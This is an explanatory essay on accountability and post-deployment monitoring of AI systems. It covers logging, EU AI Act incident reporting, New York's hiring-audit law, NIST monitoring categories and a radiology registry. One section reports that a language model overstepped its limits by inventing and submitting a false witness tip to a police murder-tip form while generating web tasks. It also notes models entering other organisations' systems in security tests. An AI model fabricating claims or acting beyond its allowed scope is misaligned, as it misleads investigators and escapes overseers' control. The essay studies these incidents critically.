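Responsibility means having a task. The night nurse is responsible for taking a patient's readings, whether or not anyone asks about them. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear another penalty for harm. It can exist without accountability, and accountability can exist without it. A hospital's insurer can pay a family to settle a claim without anyone giving an explanation, and an inquiry can question a doctor who owes no money.

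Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what happened from records. Accountability requires someone to give an explanation, and even a perfect log of every reading and score only provides material for it. Engineers sometimes present traceability as if it were accountability.

### One missed case and three incomplete records

Suppose the patient in bed 12 develops sepsis at five in the morning, the alert never sounds and the patient dies two days later. At two o'clock the alert's score was 0.46, and the threshold was 0.50. An investigator finds three facts behind that silence:

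- In March the hospital raised the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50, because nurses had complained about false alarms.
- In May the provider released a new version of the model. The old version would have given this patient a score of 0.53.
- At two o'clock the nurse counted a breathing rate of 26 but wrote it on paper, because another patient needed help. With that reading, the new version would have returned 0.58.

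Undoing any one of these would have set off the alert, so the provider, the hospital and the nurse can each truthfully say that it would have sounded if one of the others had acted differently.

Neither the provider, the hospital nor the nurse can establish what happened alone. Only the provider can rerun the old version of the system, the hospital knows when the threshold changed, and the nurse has the paper record. The investigator needs all three records. The clocks on the provider's server and the ward's computer must also agree, since a 20-minute difference could reverse the apparent order of events.

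Even with complete records, the forum has to judge whether the hospital was right to raise the threshold. Raising it may have helped other patients by reducing false alarms. To judge the decision fairly, the forum needs the hospital's reasons from March, not reasons written after the death.

### Which record answers which question

| Question after the failure | Record that answers it | Who holds it |
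|---|---|---|
| What readings did the alert receive, and what score did it return? | Event log | Hospital, or the provider if it runs the alert remotely |
| Which version was running, and what had changed? | Version history | Provider |
| Who raised the threshold, and why? | Change record with a named owner | Hospital |
| What did the nurse see and do? | Patient's notes and the nurse's own account | Hospital and nurse |
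| Had anyone reported this problem before, and what did managers do? | Complaints and corrective actions in the management system | Provider and hospital |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. To be useful to the investigator, a log for the sepsis alert would need to include the score, each reading as the alert received it, the time it arrived, the version and the threshold.

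Two standards are meant to supply such detail. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, and organisations are supposed to use it with a risk management system. The European draft EN 18229-1, which refers to ISO/IEC 24970, distinguishes changes inside a system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes around it, such as new users, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The draft also covers how to choose which events to log, which ones deployers need and what the instructions should explain about them. Neither text was final in June 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was out for public enquiry.

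Accountability also depends on how long the logs are kept. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, while the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. If the family complains after eight months, the investigator might be able to identify the exact model but not the readings it received. The patient's notes would still include the breathing rate, but they would not show that it reached the alert system four hours late. Keeping the logs longer also increases the privacy risk, because they contain health data.

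A version history should record every change to the model, the code around it and the settings, with the date, the tests run beforehand and the person who approved it. The hospital and the provider both need one, because the hospital sets the threshold. Each entry should name an individual, since "approved by the digital team" doesn't identify anyone the forum can question. The owner of the alert's performance must also have the power to act. The night nurse would be a poor choice because they can't change the threshold, the model or the number of staff.

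ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the organisational arrangements around these records. iTeh's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry for the standard, describes it as covering how organisations of any size that provide or use AI establish, maintain and continually improve an AI management system. The hospital could therefore adopt it too, whereas EN 18286 is only for providers. ISO/IEC 42001's reference list of controls includes assigned roles, a channel for staff to report concerns, event logs, and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

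After the death in bed 12, the management system's records should show whether anyone had warned of the problem earlier. A nurse might have reported in April that late readings made the alert miss patients. If the hospital logged the report, assigned it to someone and never heard back, the forum has found a failure that no event log could show. A certificate would not rule this out, because an auditor checks only a sample of records and may not pick that report.

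### The duty to report serious incidents

A forum can't ask about an incident it never hears of. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the AI Act's rule that providers of high-risk systems must report any serious incident to the authorities. An incident or malfunction counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
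- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood of this. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the provider has at most two days from becoming aware of the incident to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The first report may be incomplete if a full one follows, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.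 A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

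The provider of the sepsis alert would mostly report under different rules. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, which might include an alert that systematically missed women. A death would fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also allows at most ten days to report it. Neither law fits a learning system well. An alert that meets its specification by catching 80% of sepsis cases still misses 60 of every 300, and it isn't clear that a miss within the expected rate counts as an incident. The authorities won't see a pattern if the provider reports none of these misses, but if it reports all 60, they may not notice one caused by a faulty update.

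Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission states in its template for these reports that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This should make companies less reluctant to report, although lawyers may still worry about how a court would treat the report.

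### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form with an invented claim that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted it.

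ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, which makes it hard to know whether the next false tip would be too. Anthropic described this and several other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

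Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic could quote the tip word for word and that the police found it in the site's files once they knew to look. Traceability was therefore good, but apparently nobody connected the record with a problem for more than two months.

The actor here is Anthropic, since a model can't bear consequences. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A forum should therefore ask who wrote and approved those instructions, as well as what the model did with them. The police passed judgement, calling the delay "unacceptable", and demanded stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It is much less clear whether the police could have imposed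 any consequences if Anthropic had refused.

Article 73 would almost certainly not cover this case, because nobody suffered serious harm. Even if it did, its deadlines would not have helped much. They run from the day a provider becomes aware of an incident, so the nine days between discovery and notification would have met the 15-day limit, and the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. Because a company that rarely looks for incidents has fewer to report under such a rule, a reporting deadline only works alongside a duty to look for them.

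US lawmakers pressed this point over a different incident, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, because the company's first response had not addressed the question. The office also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. These are the right questions for a forum to ask, but the need to repeat one suggests that accountability depends heavily on the power to compel an answer.

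### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried to create accountability through audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out these duties in its presentation *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

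For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the results in late 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the employer decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a program's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, while a company that uses the same program but weights all three equally doesn't. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights.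 Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing audit could mean that an employer has no such tool, has judged it outside the law, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. These clients had a financial reason to do so, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a bad result could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

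By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including those applicants could often push a tool's impact ratio below 0.8. The city kept no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier record and left the forum with little evidence for judging them.

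The forum was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

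Better enforcement would still leave employers discretion over whether the law applies to them. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to prove how much weight the employer gave to a score. The city could instead cover every tool that scores or ranks candidates, since outsiders can check far more easily whether a tool does that. It could also require employers that claim an exemption to file a signed statement with their reasons. A named person would then be responsible for the claim, and a false claim could have consequences. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format, which would at least make the existing audits usable.

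### Whether the paperwork reduces harm

Sceptics object that records like these shift blame without making anyone safer. For example, a hospital could ask nurses to click "alert status reviewed" at the start of every shift. The click would take time away from patients and prevent no harm, but after a death the hospital could cite it as proof that the nurse had reviewed an alert the nurse had no way to check. Records can even discourage people from looking for problems, as with the employers who had reason to avoid or hide an audit.

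The objection holds for records that nobody uses to change anything. But in the case of bed 12, no one could have found the cause without records from all three parties. The hospital might have disciplined the nurse and left the threshold and the new version unchanged, and the system could then have missed another patient. Records reduce harm if they lead to a correction, so the forum has to reach whoever can make that correction.

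People may also behave differently because they expect to answer for their decisions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers had stopped using automated tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. The law therefore changed conduct, but it may not have reduced discrimination. Managers who read applications themselves may be more biased than the software they gave up, and no law requires them to publish impact ratios for their own decisions.

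To find out whether New York's Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring, researchers would have to compare how applicants of different races and sexes fared before and after the law, both in New York and in similar cities without one, and include the employers that published nothing. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination, because nobody knows which employers use the hiring tools it covers. The law is good evidence that accountability fails when those being held to account can exempt themselves and the body overseeing them barely checks, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if neither were true.

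Hospitals could run a fairer test. Of 20 hospitals using the sepsis alert, ten chosen by lot would review every missed case with the provider and have the power to change the threshold or restore an earlier version. The other ten would only keep the logs. After two years, doctors who don't know which group each hospital was in would read a sample of patient records and count the people with sepsis who were treated late. They should not count incident reports, because a hospital that looks harder for incidents will report more of them. If late treatment falls clearly further in the hospitals with reviews, the records are worth keeping. The sceptics are right if it doesn't and those hospitals have only disciplined more nurses.

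## Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can review a missed sepsis case only if it knows the alert missed it, and monitoring lets it find out without waiting for a complaint. Someone measures the system repeatedly while it is in use, compares each result with a threshold, and responds in an agreed way when a result crosses it. For example, the hospital might calculate the share of sepsis cases the alert flagged each month, set a lower limit of 63%, and name the doctor who must review the missed cases within a week if the share falls below it.

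Logging only collects the data for monitoring. The hospital could store every score for ten years without anyone calculating how many cases the alert missed. Anthropic also had a record of the false tip in Philadelphia long before anyone noticed the problem.

An auditor can check things that a monthly figure doesn't measure, such as whether the hospital counts sepsis cases properly. But if audits are a year apart, a fault can go unnoticed for most of that year. Audits and monthly figures work well together, since an auditor can also check whether anyone responded to the last few alarms.

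### NIST's six categories

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues define monitoring more loosely, as any measurement after a system has gone into at least partial use. They divide monitoring into six categories, which they acknowledge overlap.

| Category | Question | Possible measurement for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
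| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of confirmed sepsis cases flagged each month |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Minutes per week without readings from the wards |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss without seeing the patient |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Failed attempts to log in to the alert's server |
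| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Number of threshold changes with no named approver |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Antibiotic use across all the hospitals that have the alert |

Rao and colleagues drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 they held separate online workshops for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. They revised the categories in response and expanded the literature review to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by category and by the type of problem each described. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or which problem does the most harm.

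Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, and security a smaller share. This could mean that researchers have neglected how people use these systems. For instance, workshop participants warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a hospital that relied on such a survey would hear mostly from dissatisfied nurses.

Some problems affect all six categories. Rao and colleagues found no trusted guidelines for choosing methods and tools, and participants often didn't know what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Companies share little information about incidents or about how customers use their models. Monitoring costs money, and one participant said there is no incentive to build it unless customers demand it. Qualified staff are hard to find. Other problems affect only one category, such as logs scattered across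 many servers or a lack of reliable data on the right answers.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical mechanisms for running AI responsibly. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic conditions. The mechanisms rarely linked a warning to the person who had to act on it. A hospital that buys a monitoring tool will therefore probably have to work out for itself how to respond to warnings.

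### Two kinds of drift

Drift in a system's inputs is relatively easy to detect, because the hospital can compare this month's readings with those from a reference period without knowing which patients had sepsis. Suppose its laboratory measures blood lactate 5,000 times a month, with an average of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The monthly average would typically vary by about 0.014 by chance. If a new analyser reads 0.1 too high, the shift is about seven times that size, and the hospital would easily detect it.

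It is harder to tell whether the shift matters, because with enough readings a test will detect changes far too small to affect any patient. An engineer can check this by subtracting 0.1 from the new readings, rerunning the alert and counting the patients who cross the threshold in only one of the two runs.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look the same. A ward might start to admit patients on a new drug that suppresses fever. If other patients have normal temperatures anyway, the ward's average may barely move, but a normal temperature is now less reassuring than it was. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can get worse without any obvious failure, while standard measures such as processor and memory use remain normal. The hospital needs to know what happened to the patients to detect this kind of drift.

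### Late answers and stand-ins

Information about whether an AI system's output was correct often arrives late. A hospital might confirm a sepsis diagnosis only when a doctor reviews the record after discharge. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), notes in a guide to monitoring that providers often can't calculate error rates in real time, and recommends moving such measures to periodic reviews.

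A hospital will not find out about some of the sepsis cases its alert misses unless it looks for them. Suppose it admits 1,667 patients a month and 50 of them develop sepsis. The alert flags 200 patients, including 40 of the 50. The ten missed cases are among the other 1,467 patients, so a doctor who read 100 of those records at random would find less than one on average. It is more efficient to review only the patients who received antibiotics, moved to intensive care or died. However, this method overlooks anyone whose sepsis nobody treated or noticed, which makes the alert look better than it is.

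A hospital can use a proxy in the meantime, a measurement that is available sooner and should change along with the one it wants. It could track how many alerts sound each day, or how often a doctor orders a blood culture within an hour of an alert. A sudden change is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove the alert has got worse, because doctors may order fewer cultures when the ward is short of staff.

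Proxies also tend to stop being reliable once they become targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law, which participants in NIST's workshops raised. For example, if managers rank wards by the share of alerts that nurses acknowledge within five minutes, nurses will acknowledge alerts before seeing the patient.

Another proxy is agreement between models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* notes that hospitals commonly leave radiology AI unmonitored, and proposes checking a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull against a group of other models. Disagreement can flag doubtful cases within seconds. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar scans may make the same mistakes.

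### When prevention looks like error

A sepsis alert is meant to change what happens to patients, which makes its later results hard to interpret. Suppose 50 patients a month would develop sepsis without intervention. The alert flags 40 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it flags, is 80%. Nurses respond quickly, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 40.

The records now show 30 cases of sepsis, of which the alert flagged 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%. The 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented by treatment count as false alarms, because they had an alert but no sepsis. More effective treatment therefore makes the alert look less accurate, even though the alert has not changed.

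Retraining on these records would make matters worse. The 20 saved patients appear in them as people with worrying readings who stayed well, so the model could learn that such readings are harmless. AESIA's example of the opposite problem is a program that recommends staff for promotion. The company promotes the people the program recommends and then trains it on the results, so it makes the same kinds of recommendations with increasing confidence.

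AESIA suggests using a control sample to deal with such problems. The company would keep assessing some employees the old way and compare the results. A hospital can't easily do the same, since hiding an alert about a patient who may have sepsis puts that patient in danger. It could withhold alerts only for patients whose scores are just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would still need ethical approval. This would measure the alert's effect on borderline patients only.

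A safer approach is to have doctors review a sample of patients who had an alert but didn't develop sepsis, and judge whether each was in the early stages of a serious infection. A blood culture taken before the first dose of antibiotics can help, because later treatment doesn't change its result. The culture won't settle every case, because many patients with sepsis test negative. The hospital should also track deaths and delays in treatment. If the alert's apparent sensitivity falls while fewer patients die of sepsis, prevention is a more likely explanation than a broken model.

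### How long a fall takes to notice

Even with prompt and correct diagnoses, chance can hide a large fault. Suppose the hospital confirms 50 sepsis cases a month and the alert normally flags 80% of them. The monthly figure varies even if nothing is wrong, and its standard error, or typical chance variation, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

A common rule is to raise the alarm when a figure falls more than three standard errors below its normal level. Here that limit is 80% minus 17 points, or about 63%, so the alarm sounds if the alert flags 31 or fewer of the 50 cases.

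Now a software update reduces the alert's true sensitivity to 65%. In a typical month it will flag 32 or 33 cases, just above the limit. Each month there is about a 38% chance that it flags 31 or fewer and triggers the alarm, so detection takes about 2.6 months on average (1/0.38). There is a 6% chance that the problem is still undetected after six months. The alert misses an average of 7.5 extra patients a month, so about 20 more patients will typically go unflagged before the alarm sounds, or about 27 if the hospital takes another month to confirm its diagnoses.

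Ten such hospitals using the same version could pool their figures. With 500 cases a month, the standard error would shrink to 1.8 points and the limit would rise to about 75%. A fall to 65% would be far below that limit, so the hospitals would almost certainly detect it in the first month.

A single hospital could instead raise its limit to two standard errors below normal, or about 69%, but it would get more false alarms.

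| | 50 cases, three standard errors | 50 cases, two standard errors | 500 cases, three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| Monthly chance of detecting a fall to 65% | 38% | 72% | Almost 100% |
| Monthly chance of detecting a fall to 75% | 3% | 16% | 44% |
| Monthly chance of a false alarm at 80% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 32 | About 1 in 500 |

One false alarm in 32 months sounds harmless. But the hospital will probably track more than one figure, because it also wants to know about women, older patients and individual wards. With 20 such figures and the same chance of error for each, it should expect about seven false alarms a year at two standard errors, compared with one every 20 months at three. Staff who investigate seven alarms and find nothing may not look very hard at the eighth. (Figures for individual groups also rest on fewer cases, so real faults in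 them take even longer to detect.)

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the hospital responds. The hospital could have a doctor read the missed cases when the figure drops below 69%, since an unnecessary review takes a few hours. It could wait until the figure drops below 63% to restore the previous version of the model, because an unnecessary switch could harm patients if the new version is better.

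Pooling can hide a fault that affects only one hospital. If a new analyser reduces sensitivity to 65% at one hospital and the other nine stay at 80%, the pooled figure falls only to 78.5%. The chance of an alarm is about 2% a month, so detection would take around four years. Each hospital therefore needs to follow its own figure as well. The pooled figure works well for detecting faults that all the hospitals share, such as a bad update from the provider.

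### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by AESIA as it stood in December 2025) requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant performance data throughout a system's life, so that they can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces that use a system don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

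The provider must base this monitoring on a plan included in the technical documentation. The article required the European Commission to issue a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The provider of a medical device such as the sepsis alert may add the required elements to the monitoring plan it already has under medical device law, if this gives an equivalent level of protection.

The data can come from deployers or from other sources, and this is a likely weak point. The provider has the duty to monitor, but the hospital has the diagnoses. According to AESIA, deployers mainly have to report incidents and abnormal behaviour to the provider. A slow fall in sensitivity won't look abnormal to a nurse who sees one or two sepsis cases a week. The provider of the alert would do well to put a monthly count of confirmed and missed cases into its contract with the hospital. (The separate duty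 to report serious incidents doesn't fill the gap, because it starts only once someone has linked harm to the system.)

AESIA's guide is more specific than the Act, though it is not legally binding. It describes a system with separate parts for collecting data, storing them, sending automatic warnings and letting supervisors look into the details. Every indicator has an acceptable range and an explanation of what leaving it means. In AESIA's example, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. The system warns the supervisors, who review the records and write a report on what happened, how many pumps it affected and what they have done about it.

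Detecting slow changes also requires periodic tests. If three successive tests give accuracies of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%, all exceed a minimum of 98%, but a supervisor who has kept the earlier results can see the decline. AESIA also warns providers to be suspicious when results improve without any change to the system, because users may have learned to give it the inputs it handles best.

The guide is less helpful on where to set the limits. One of its examples gives 80% to 100% as an acceptable range for recall (sensitivity) without specifying the number of cases. If the hospital applied that range to an alert with a true sensitivity of 80%, it would get a false alarm in about 42% of months. A provider should work out how many confirmed cases it will have before choosing the limit.

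### A registry that pools results

Radiologists in the United States already have a system for pooled monitoring. The American College of Radiology (ACR), their professional body, introduced a registry called Assess-AI in late 2024. ACR (2026) lists 12 tasks that the registry covers, including finding bleeding inside the skull, blood clots in the lungs and fractures of the neck.

Participating hospitals submit the AI tool's result for each scan, the radiologist's written report, details of the scan and the patient's demographic data. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that the hospital removes identifying details first, and that the date of the scan is the only protected health information it has to send. A language model then extracts a simple answer from the report, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding. The registry compares this answer with the AI tool's result and calculates how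 often the two agree. Each hospital can see its rate next to the national figure and the rates of similar hospitals. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus $500 to register.

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) advises hospitals to review these figures monthly and to set thresholds that trigger a review of individual cases. Staff can then re-identify the scans on which the tool and the radiologist disagreed, and look at each image alongside both results. In a hypothetical example, agreement falls after a scanner software upgrade. The hospital filters its results by scanner and software version, finds the connection and raises it with the AI vendor. Comparing results with other hospitals also helps to distinguish local faults from shared ones, since a bad update should affect every hospital that installed it.

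Monitoring AI is easier in radiology than in sepsis, because the radiologist's report usually arrives soon after the scan and later treatment can't change what the scan showed. But the report is an imperfect standard for checking the AI. A radiologist who sees the AI result before writing the report may be swayed by it, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

A tool's overall agreement with radiologists can hide a serious fault, just as accuracy can. If radiologists find bleeding on 40 of 1,000 head scans, a tool that never reports bleeding will still agree with them on 96% of scans. Hospitals should therefore check agreement separately on the scans where the radiologist found an abnormality.

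The language model's mistakes matter most for those scans. Suppose the AI tool finds 36 of the 40 bleeds, but the language model misreads 2% of the reports and so wrongly records bleeding in about 19 of the 960 clear scans. Anyone using the language model's labels would count about 58 bleeds, and the tool would appear to find only around 60% of them instead of 90%. A sudden fall in the tool's detection rate would still be visible if the rate of misreading stayed the same. But if the registry switched to a better language model, every hospital's tool would seem to improve immediately.

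*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) studied 332,809 head scans from 37 practices, taken over about six months. Reading every report by hand is hardly practical at this scale. ACR acknowledges that language models make mistakes, calls their answers "surrogate ground truth" and says it monitors their performance. *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of open-source language models gave more consistent and reliable answers than a single one.

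The registry started small, with four health systems fully live and dozens more preparing to join, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Accreditation may now encourage others to join. In December 2026 ACR announced a programme to accredit radiology departments that use AI, which will assess their continuous monitoring among other things. It will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). In professional guidance approved earlier in the year, ACR had already asked departments to monitor for drift and to define rules for when to stop using a tool.

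### Monitoring a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model's answers have no reference to be checked against, such as a radiologist's report. People ask chatbots for everything from recipes to legal advice, and mostly don't say whether the answer was good. Developers can monitor these models in three ways, and usually need more than one.

The simplest way to monitor a deployed system is to have people read a random sample of its conversations. This works for common faults. If reviewers find a mistake in 50 of 1,000 answers, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 7%. Sampling works badly for rare faults, because even if reviewers find none in 1,000 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the rule of three). Reviewers can find more problems by concentrating on risky subjects, but they must then correct for this when they estimate the overall rate.

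Automated graders, which are language models that judge another model's answers, can check far more conversations than people can. But when a fault is rare, most of the conversations they flag can be false alarms, even if their error rate is low. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain dangerous medical advice, and a grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of the flagged conversations are dangerous.

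A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But if the grader wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless conversations and the developer believes the figure is 1%, the estimate is negative. The correction is useless unless the developer knows the false-flag rate very precisely, which requires people to check many thousands of harmless conversations.

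An automated grader's error rate depends on the task, the model and the instructions, so developers should measure it for each use and publish it with the results. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that the uncertainty in monitoring results is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

Usage analysis shows what people do with a model without analysts reading individual conversations. Typically, a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only a description of each group and its size. Anthropic's Clio works this way. A developer might learn from such a tool that many nurses use a chatbot to calculate drug doses, a use nobody had tested, and then validate the chatbot for it.

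Rao and colleagues describe several limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. The tool can't establish what a user intended, its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and chats don't show a model's full effects on society. Clio also has to trade detail for privacy. If analysts can see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, 40 people trying to make a poison will not appear as a group of their own. Usage analysis is therefore much better at finding unexpected common uses than rare and dangerous ones.

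All three approaches need access to the conversations. When a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations. Participants in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A hospital that runs one has to do the monitoring itself.

### Whether monitoring becomes surveillance

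Critics worry that a system built to monitor an AI model will end up monitoring its users. This could easily happen with the indicators AESIA lists, which include the number of interactions per user, the average time between them and the number of places a user logs in from. AESIA says that providers can apply such indicators to individual users. For example, a hospital with these data for its sepsis alert could tell which nurse takes longest to respond.

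Removing names doesn't fully protect people's privacy. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of a person's activity can identify them even when their account number doesn't. Software that searches for personal details can also miss the most sensitive ones. In a study of public chatbot conversations, such software mostly failed to recognise the private content of sexually explicit stories.

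For measuring performance, though, the objection is fairly weak, since the hospital needs very little personal information. To calculate the alert's sensitivity, it can add up two numbers each month: how many patients had sepsis and how many of them the alert flagged. It can send those to the provider and keep the patients' records to itself. Assess-AI collects more than this, but the key that connects a scan to a patient stays at the hospital. (Very small counts can still identify someone.)

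The objection is much stronger when the purpose is to catch misuse. A developer that wants to stop someone from planning an attack with its model has to find that person's account, which it can't do from a total. It also has to scan the conversations of many innocent people. In the example above, false flags would expose 9,990 of them to a human reader for every 900 justified cases. Some harms may be serious enough to warrant this, but the developer should then disclose that it scans conversations, restrict who can read the flagged ones, delete the harmless ones quickly and give users a way to appeal.

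The logs used to monitor an AI system can also be used to judge the nurses who work with it, so promises about privacy mean little without limits on use. A hospital could agree in writing with its nurses that managers will see response times only for whole wards, and that nobody may use them in disciplinary cases. This would protect the nurses and keep the data reliable. A nurse who expects to be judged on every dismissed alert will stop dismissing them, and the hospital will no longer be able to tell which alerts were useless.

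## Which bodies could run the monitoring

If the hospital does the monitoring, its nurses have to trust it to keep that promise. If the provider does it, patients have to trust the company to report faults in its own product. An outside body would lose less by publishing a bad result, but it would need access to the hospital's diagnoses and the provider's model.

### Four tests for a monitoring body

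Access means the body can get the data it needs. For the sepsis alert, it needs the scores, the diagnoses, the version history and, for some faults, the model itself. Competence means having enough people with the skill to interpret the data every month. Independence depends on what the body stands to lose by reporting a bad result, such as a fee, a future job or a friendship. Power to compel means it can make an unwilling company provide evidence and correct faults.

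The ratings in this table are rough judgements about typical bodies of each kind.

| Body | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or provider | Full for the model, poor for patients | High | None | Can change the product itself |
| Deployer | Diagnoses and staff, but not the model | Varies widely | Partial, since it chose the product | Its contract and the off switch |
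| Private evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | High at a few | Depends on who picks and pays it | None, unless a law grants it |
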